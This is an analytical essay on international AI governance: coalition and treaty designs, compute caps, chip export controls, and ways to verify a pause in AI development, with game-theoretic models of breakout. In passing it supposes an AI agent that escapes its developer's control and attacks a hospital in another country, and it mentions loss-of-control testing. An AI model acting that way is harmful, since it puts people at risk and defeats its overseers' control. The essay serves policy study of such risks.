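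In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chip-making machines and deny both to adversaries. Members would also coordinate tests of new models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and governments could block a model that failed. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.

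Middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea can't match the two leaders in AI, but they can test models, set rules for their own markets and withhold some supplies. In 2024 eight countries and the European Union joined the United States in a network of AI safety institutes that share testing methods. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

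States could deter each other from racing ahead in AI without a treaty, by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each great power would watch its rivals' projects and threaten to disable any that seemed close to giving its owner a decisive lead. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival came to dominate it, and expects to lose 30 from retaliation if it sabotages the rival's project. If sabotage is sure to work, the government has reason to use it once it thinks the project has more than a 30% chance of making the rival dominant. The rival can therefore keep developing AI until that estimate gets close to 30%, but it won't know exactly when that happens, and a false alarm could start a war.

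| Design | Members | Main obligations | Reward for joining | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Stop large training runs, declare chips, ban some research | Supervised use of AI chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| Coalition of democracies | Democracies, then others that meet its standards | Test models, deny chips to adversaries | Chips, chip-making machines, mutual defence | Exclusion |
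| Middle-power initiatives | Mostly countries other than the two leaders | Share testing methods, set safety rules | Expertise and influence over the rules | Fines or loss of market access, where a law provides for them |
| Threatened sabotage | None | None | None | Damage to the project |

Only MIRI's draft limits how much computation its members can use to train AI. In Amodei's coalition, developers could make a model as powerful as they liked, provided it passed the tests.

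### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft measures training by the number of floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, over 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if inspectors approve it first |
| New model, under 10²² | No approval needed |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, over 10²³ | Banned |

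The treaty would ban new models trained with more than about a third of the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that level. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they chose a low figure out of caution. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it judged safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

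Members would also have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the draft's assumptions, they could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴. At the same rate per chip, a single hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the limit in 28 hours.

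A cap on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the cap would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. This may be its hardest demand to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers could do some of the banned work.

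### Who has to join, and what they would get

An agreement needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Some countries matter to the agreement because of what they make. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on those processors. Taiwan's membership would be awkward because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it admits international inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

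At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, which would govern the coalition by consensus. Each could veto the technical body's decisions. The council's members would pay the regular budget, so small countries could join cheaply. But the council could amend the treaty for everyone without a vote by the other members. Governments that think the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminates against them, as India's does, would probably object even more to this arrangement.

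Countries that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips and the machines that make them. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell these countries other advanced chips, including many used in cars and household electronics. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that members could ban imports of AI services from outsiders, partly so that companies with no safety costs couldn't undercut members' companies. If necessary, the coalition could also stop outsiders from renting its chips over the internet.

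Members could keep their chips under supervision and run existing AI on them. Private companies could still own the data centres. Poorer members could use the coalition's computers for socially beneficial work and would get technical help. These benefits would turn part of what the coalition provides into a club good, as the tariff does in a climate club.

This is a good offer to a country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and businesses, but it's worth much less to a government that wants superintelligence for itself, because supervision exists to prevent that. The reward also creates a risk, since a country could join, build chip factories and then leave. Sales of chip-making machines, even between members, would therefore need the approval of both the United States and China. The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips.

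### How the penalties escalate

A member that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The suspect would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order an inspection, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

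As a last resort, the draft would allow "protective actions", ranging from cyberattacks on an AI project to seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. Any member could take such action against another member or an outsider if it had credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence. It would not need the council's permission, though the council would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

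Letting each member act alone avoids the kind of delay that weakened the response to Iran's nuclear programme. It doesn't solve second-order free-riding, because an attack is dangerous and every member would rather another did it. A member could also misread secrecy at a data centre, as American officials misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors.

Scher and colleagues argue that the draft agreement should explicitly provide for the use of force, because clear threats deter better and written conditions make abuse harder. The draft forbids using a protective action to take territory or change a government. A state that fears its neighbours may still think the clause gives them a licence to attack.

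### If the United States or China defected

These penalties would work best against countries too weak to resist them. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block both an inspection of itself and a finding that it had cheated. The Soviet Union had a similar veto over complaints about biological weapons.

The other power would still have its own intelligence-gathering, and inspectors in the suspect's declared data centres. It would learn quickly if the suspect expelled them, but it might not have long to respond. With 100,000 H100s, a defector could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours and 10²⁶ in about twelve days. Nobody knows how far a model trained with that much computation would be from superintelligence, or therefore how long the other power would have to respond.

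A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is hard to believe because carrying it out could start a nuclear war. Sanctions would be safer but probably too slow. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that countries with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were unsure they could stop a defector. That prospect is also the main deterrent, because each power would have reason to comply if it thought cheating would restart a race it preferred to avoid and couldn't quickly win.

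A state that withdrew openly would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, disable its AI chips or hand them over. A small country might do this under pressure, but a great power that had decided to race almost certainly wouldn't.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. Each power could install switches that let it shut down the other's chips, or the two could keep important data centres in third countries. Chips could also need a licence that several governments renewed regularly. With 30-day licences, a defector could use its chips for at most a month after the others stopped renewing the licences. If the defector had no hidden chips and couldn't break the locks, this would stop a breakout that took four months, but not one that took three weeks.

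### Restraining outsiders without their consent

A coalition doesn't need every country to join if outsiders can't build the dangerous technology without its help. The MIRI Technical Governance Team bases its case on how few companies are involved in making AI chips. Apart from TSMC and ASML, the main ones are Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and three companies that dominate the fast memory used in them. If these companies' governments cooperated, a country outside the coalition would find it very hard to replace even one of the companies.

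Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If the outsiders' stock shrank by a quarter each year, they would have less than a third of it left after four years. But better training methods would let them do more with each chip. They could offset the losses by cutting the computation required for a given result by a quarter each year. If methods kept improving at the recent rate, the outsiders' effective capacity would more than double every year.

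The recent rate of progress comes from the work of a whole industry, and a few isolated researchers would make much slower progress. The draft treaty tries to keep any remaining researchers isolated. Members would have to stop their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise helping with banned research anywhere. They would also fund safer jobs for former AI researchers, which would make it more expensive for outsiders to hire them. The plan could still fail if a few very good researchers moved abroad, or if a member secretly moved its own banned research to a country outside the treaty.

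This argument is much stronger for MIRI's coalition than for Amodei's, because MIRI's includes China, which would presumably be the main outsider in Amodei's. China already has a large stock of chips, makes some of its own and has developers close behind the American leaders. Denying it equipment could slow it down but is unlikely to stop it.

### The objection to leaving rivals out

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that the dangers Amodei fears would cross the coalition's borders. A pathogen designed with AI in a non-member country would infect people in member countries too. The coalition would also find it hardest to inspect the places that worried it most. Ryan adds that governments are more likely to follow rules they helped write. In his essay, Amodei treats developing countries mainly as recipients of benefits, although their weak health systems and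 cyber defences leave them especially exposed.

Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification, and that a body broader than any single coalition have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. He points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors were meant for rivals as well as allies.

He is right that a coalition can't inspect a country it has excluded. But a seat in a UN process doesn't oblige a government to accept inspections, and a treaty that needs everyone's consent may require very little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was strong partly because the two superpowers wanted it to succeed. Neither Washington nor Beijing currently wants a body that could restrict its own AI.

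Amodei could reply that his coalition is a first step, since he hopes the whole world will eventually join. A strong coalition might also bargain better with China by offering chips in return for restraint, but only if it was willing to sell them. And if China expected the democracies to use their lead to dominate it, denying it chips would give it more reason to race, whatever they offered later.

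### Chip controls as a test

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have already tried to hold back a country outside their group, China, by restricting exports. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Dutch government had kept ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. Under American pressure, the Dutch restricted some older models in 2023, and Japan restricted 23 kinds of equipment. The three countries have no treaty, and each licenses its own companies' exports, as CoCom's members did.

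The controls cost American chip designers customers, and equipment makers in all three countries lose customers too. In April 2025, Washington blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. ASML's loss was less obvious because Chinese companies rushed to buy the machines that were still legal. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to more than a third in 2024. These purchases reduced the cost of the first round of controls but made any further round more expensive for the Netherlands.

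China can also retaliate. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their new rules, it announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands depend on one another more for some products than for others. The Netherlands can withhold ASML's best machines without help, since nobody else makes them. But American and Japanese companies compete to sell equipment for other steps in chip-making. If only one of the two countries stops selling to China, its companies lose business and China buys from the other.

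The controls have leaked in several ways.

- **Delay.** The Japanese and Dutch rules took effect nine to eleven months after the American ones, which gave Chinese companies time to stock up.
- **Smuggling.** The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.
- **Intermediaries.** Also in 2024, investigators found a TSMC-made part in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC was not allowed to supply.
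- **Renting.** Chinese companies could use advanced chips in data centres abroad without importing them.

The United States then loosened its own controls. In July 2025 it said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. That December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. The H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 10,000 H200s could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft in little more than a day.

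These licences weakened the allies' reasons to restrict their own exports. Suppose that restricting equipment sales to China costs the Netherlands 3 units a year in lost sales and brings it 5 in security, because China has less computing power. If American chip sales restore half of the computing power China lost, the security benefit falls to 2.5, less than the lost sales, and the Netherlands would do better to sell its machines. It would also see Washington collecting a share of the revenue from chip sales to China after asking its allies to restrict their sales there.

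An American official could answer that selling China chips, but not the machines to make them, keeps it dependent on a supply that Washington can cut off. That argument is reasonable, but the policy requires the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of machines so that an American company can sell chips.

China bought few H200s. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. The H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. The restrictions Washington had announced four days earlier also covered chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

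Amodei, whose company benefits when Chinese competitors lack chips, credits the controls with much of America's lead in AI and wants allies to tighten theirs too. But if Bessent is right, an advantage of many years in making chips has produced a lead in AI that Amodei himself puts at rarely more than a year. China has had imported, smuggled and rented chips, so stricter controls might have worked better. Even so, the record gives little reason to think that a coalition could stop a country as capable as China by denying it supplies.

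### What governments have agreed

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit its development. After their September summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI, due to meet by November, and a channel for urgent messages about incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

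Neither arrangement restricts anything, but the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control attacked a hospital in the other country. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

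MIRI's plan is to reach its treaty in stages. The two governments would set up secure communication channels in the second stage and start negotiating limits on training in the third. They have skipped much of the first two stages, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

If both sides kept to the unwritten November understanding that Bessent described, neither could launch a major military operation without a person's involvement. That understanding is broader than the one President Biden and Xi reached in 2024, that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "major" is undefined, and neither side could easily tell whether a person or a program had made the other's decision.

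Britain's plan is still only a proposal. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027 and wants the members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
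- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of criminals.

The proposal contains no limit on training and no penalty. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and because the group works by consensus, the United States could block even these aims. Trump has already rejected global regulation of AI. Britain's best chance of restricting AI may be the technical standards that its AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami. Any government could write them into law, and companies would then have to meet them to sell in that country, even if the United States and China hadn't signed the compact.

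## Verifying a pause in AI development and judging how long it can last

Suppose the United States and China agreed to a pause, in which both stopped making their AI more capable but kept using what they had. Each would have to watch the other for secret training and research.

Most plans for verifying a pause start with chips, because inspectors can count them, whereas anyone can copy code or data without leaving a trace. Frontier AI also needs more and more chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computation used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

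### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Few companies can make them, so inspectors could record each one at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect this to work for now, since nobody can build an advanced chip factory in secret. If the tracking failed, members could halt production.

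Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it didn't look for smaller sites.

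Inspectors could count chips and install cameras in declared data centres as soon as governments let them in, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. A more technical method would estimate a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But AI chips often break down, so a missing reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved or tampered with the chip.

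### Looking for hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognising data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. Electricity records can help, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A government might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding the largest would be difficult.

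How much this matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. At the speed assumed for MIRI's draft treaty, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest limit in 28 hours and the middle one in 12 days, but would take more than three years to reach the highest. With 100,000 H100s, it could reach the highest in about four months. A high limit is therefore easier to police, but it allows much more powerful AI.

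Supporters of a pause are more optimistic. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Its main claims about verification, as summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, are that about 99% of the relevant computing power would be in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects.

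But 1% of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 200,000, which is more than enough to exceed a low limit. Even a slow secret project can also catch up during a pause, because the open projects have stopped.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The simplest way to verify that a chip complies with a pause is to switch it off and check that it stays off. But members will want to keep many chips running for their customers, and these can also train new models. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check what the running chips are computing without revealing it to a rival.

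1. Devices in the data centre's network turn the data passing through them into short codes, called cryptographic commitments. A code doesn't reveal the data, but it prevents the owner from later passing off different data as the original.
2. The owner gives the codes to the inspectors and keeps the data.
3. The owner later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre. The rivals have built this centre together and guard it together, and neither can see the data inside.
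4. Computers in the neutral centre confirm that the data match the codes, run tests that both sides have approved, and report only whether the work broke the rules.

The tests might, for example, repeat part of a declared training run to see whether it gives the declared result.

Some of Nvidia's chips already have a feature called confidential computing that could replace the network devices. It hides a computation even from the machine's owner and can certify which code ran. But Nvidia did not design its first version for AI chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Rivals also can't examine the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, so they could never be sure that it had no hidden flaw. The network devices could be much simpler, and the rivals could make them together in an older factory.

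In 2025 Harack and colleagues thought such devices might take only several months to design, build and install, while a large-scale system for checking data centres would take a few years of serious effort. They acknowledged that nobody knew how much the network version would cost or how hard it would be to install widely. The neutral data centre would be an obvious target for spies, because both sides would send it their most valuable secrets. None of these methods would work on undeclared chips.

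Governments could start preparing to verify a pause before they agree to one. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### Watching the researchers

Counting chips doesn't stop people from finding better ways to use them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

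Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, though, so researchers eventually need a big data centre to test them. Inspectors could check the training runs in declared data centres for methods that were unknown before the pause. These checks wouldn't find a secret laboratory, but they would make it harder for one to use the biggest computers.

Scher lists 28 possible measures and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the American securities regulator does, which gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant might also need asylum for their family.

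In declared laboratories, an AI system could read all the code and report only breaches. The inspectors would need proof that it had seen everything and that nobody had tricked it.

Monitoring people is feasible partly because perhaps only tens of thousands can advance frontier AI. Monitoring them will become less effective as AI takes over more of the research. A secret project that needs only chips and a copied model has few employees who might inform on it. Scher also warns that governments could use the same monitoring to suppress political opponents or legitimate science.

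The checks differ in what they would expose and how soon members could use them.

| Check | What a rival could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Production volumes, customers and perhaps manufacturing secrets | Feasible at today's few factories, if their governments agree |
| Counting and locating existing chips | The size and position of data centres | Inspections could start at once; new features built into chips would take years to spread |
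| Satellite images | Little that it couldn't already see | In use |
| Electricity records | Power use by other industries too | Needs help from the power companies |
| Checking computations | Ideally, only whether the work broke the rules | Needs new hardware and a neutral data centre |
| Monitoring research | Whatever an informant or inspector happens to know | Interviews and whistleblower schemes could start soon; automated code review needs more work |

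### What one breakout is worth

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much monitoring a pause would need and how long two rivals would be willing to maintain it. In the paper's scenario, one country is six months behind the other, and both stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. If the follower cheated while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to copy as the gap closes.

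In Gan's main example, a country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. If neither side wins outright, they share control equally, so each has 3 in total. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
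| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival stays paused | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Its rival breaks out and it stays paused | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If monitoring reveals a breakout in time, the other country will restart its own programme, because its payoff is higher from racing (1.0) than from waiting (0.6). The cheater then gets 1.0 as well. If the discovery comes too late, the cheater keeps its 3.2. A single breakout can end the game, leaving no later round in which to punish the cheater, so the prospect of future cooperation does not deter it.

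Suppose monitors discover a breakout in time with probability *q*. Cheating is then worth 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*, which is no more than the 2.5 from complying if *q* is at least 32%. The monitors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, because compared with complying, a cheat loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if not.

### Why the response window shrinks

The chance of a timely discovery depends on the response window as well as the amount of monitoring. If monitors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of doing so within *w* months is

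*q* = 1 − e^(−*mw*).

For *q* to reach 32%, *mw* must be at least 0.383. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m* in this example. Neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from a joint pause over a race (2.5 − 1.0), so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months with unrounded figures. More generally, Gan shows that a pause can last only while each country's gain from it covers the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating.

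The window shrinks even if everyone complies, because both countries keep installing chips for their customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower remains just as far behind in capability, but if it starts to cheat later, it has more chips and needs less time to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
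|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the pause isn't worth the cost of monitoring. By month 24, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would refuse to pay for it.

Small changes in the assumptions move that date a long way.

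| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs twice as much, the window has to be 13.8 months, which is longer than the 12 months available at the start. If it costs half as much, 3.45 months is enough. The limit in that case is 31.8 months because the pause is planned to last 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheat can't catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

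Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to about 2.6. The follower would have to accept inspection of its safety work as well as its training. Even so, the pause in each of these versions is much shorter than the five years in Plan A.

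### How far to trust the dates

Gan offers the numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. He models only two countries, assumes their payoffs, borrows a timetable from the AI Futures Project, and assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with that group's much higher estimates, under which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, the leader would rather let the other country cheat than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, there is less to gain from pausing and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

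The dates are less certain than the general point that a cheater will need less time next year than this year, as long as chips accumulate and nothing else changes.

The example leaves out the harm inspections do to a country's security by revealing its secrets. Coe and Vaynman consider this harm the main obstacle to arms control. If it were as large for each country as the cost of carrying out the inspections, the total burden would double and the pause would never start.

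Governments may also want monitoring to do more than deter cheating. With a 32% chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and a government that thinks a breakout could destroy it is unlikely to accept that risk. Raising the chance of discovery within the first 12-month window to 90% would take about six times as much monitoring and cost roughly 5.2, more than three times what either country would pay.

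The United States and China may be more evenly matched than the two countries in the main example. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. A pause could then start only if monitoring became much cheaper. The leader might also cheat, and the main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond. If that window shrinks too, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

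The model assumes that the follower has won once it passes the paused leader, which makes the outlook too gloomy. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months before restarting would still be first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. The breakout would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead to stop the leader from catching up, such as by disabling the leader's data centres.

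### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are more hopeful. They study a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It could certify what the chip had done, or stop it from doing forbidden work.

In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth *W*, and losing is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *v* is the chance that the first country to defect wins a race that doesn't, the agreement is stable when

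*W*(1 − *p*)*v* < 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep the chance that low. But if *W* is 2, the threshold drops to 56%, so even a small head start could make defecting worthwhile. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments would probably prefer defeat, which makes racing more tempting than the formula implies.

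The formula doesn't account for the cost of monitoring or for change over time. On Gan's reasoning, *v* would rise during a pause, because a defector would have more chips to use before anyone stopped it. An agreement could be comfortably stable at the start, with *v* at 60%, and *v* could pass 74% a year or two later even if nobody had cheated.

Aarne and Petrie think a pause would probably be more stable if processors only reported forbidden work than if they blocked it. A government that found a way around the locks could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. If the processors only reported, the rival could respond at once with all its chips, although the collapse of the pause could then set off a very fast race. Aarne and Petrie would favour locks if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they considered implausible in 2025.

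### Extending a pause or ending it in time

A cap on new chips would address the cause of the shrinking window, because the follower's catch-up time would stop falling if neither country's computing power grew. New chips are also what inspectors can track best. But chip makers would lose much of their business, and members would have to do without extra computing power for ordinary services, since the same chips can be used to serve customers or train models. Countries with few chips would object to a cap that kept them behind. Members would also have to restrict research, or better methods would gradually make up for the missing chips.

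A faster response would allow a longer pause without limiting anyone's chips. In the main example, each month needed to restart shortens the possible pause by about four months. Members would have to decide beforehand what evidence justifies a restart and who can order one. They would also have to shorten the deadline for detection as the pause went on. Inspectors who took ten months to find a breakout would be in time at the start but too late at month 12, when the follower needs only 8.6 months. But each country would have to keep researchers and data centres ready to resume work, and a team that can restart within days could break out just as quickly.

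A pause with short terms and fixed renewal dates depends less on catching cheating quickly. If the first term lasted 11 months, the leader would restart before the follower could overtake it, even if the follower had cheated undetected from the first day. A renewal at month 11 could last about eight months, and later ones would have to be shorter. At each renewal, members would have to declare their chips again and prove that they had not advanced in secret, because a follower that had closed part of the gap would need less time to close the rest. The follower would need similar protection against the leader. Either country could also demand a better deal at each renewal, and Gan's model doesn't cover that bargaining.

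Members need a plan for ending the pause, however long it lasts. After two years at Gan's rate of growth, each country would have 16 times as much computing power as when the pause began and could do research four times as fast. Gan estimates that a two-year joint pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the danger ended once the first country reached the most advanced stage. If the other country's programme then continued to the same stage, the pause would cut the risk from 99% to 79%.

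Most of the benefit could therefore disappear after the restart. To keep it, members would have to agree before the pause ends on how fast each may resume and which safety tests must come first. The follower would probably also have to do more safety research. Gan simulated a pause by the leader alone, with both programmes eventually running to completion. Raising the follower's safety research to the leader's normal level cut the risk from 94% to 62%.
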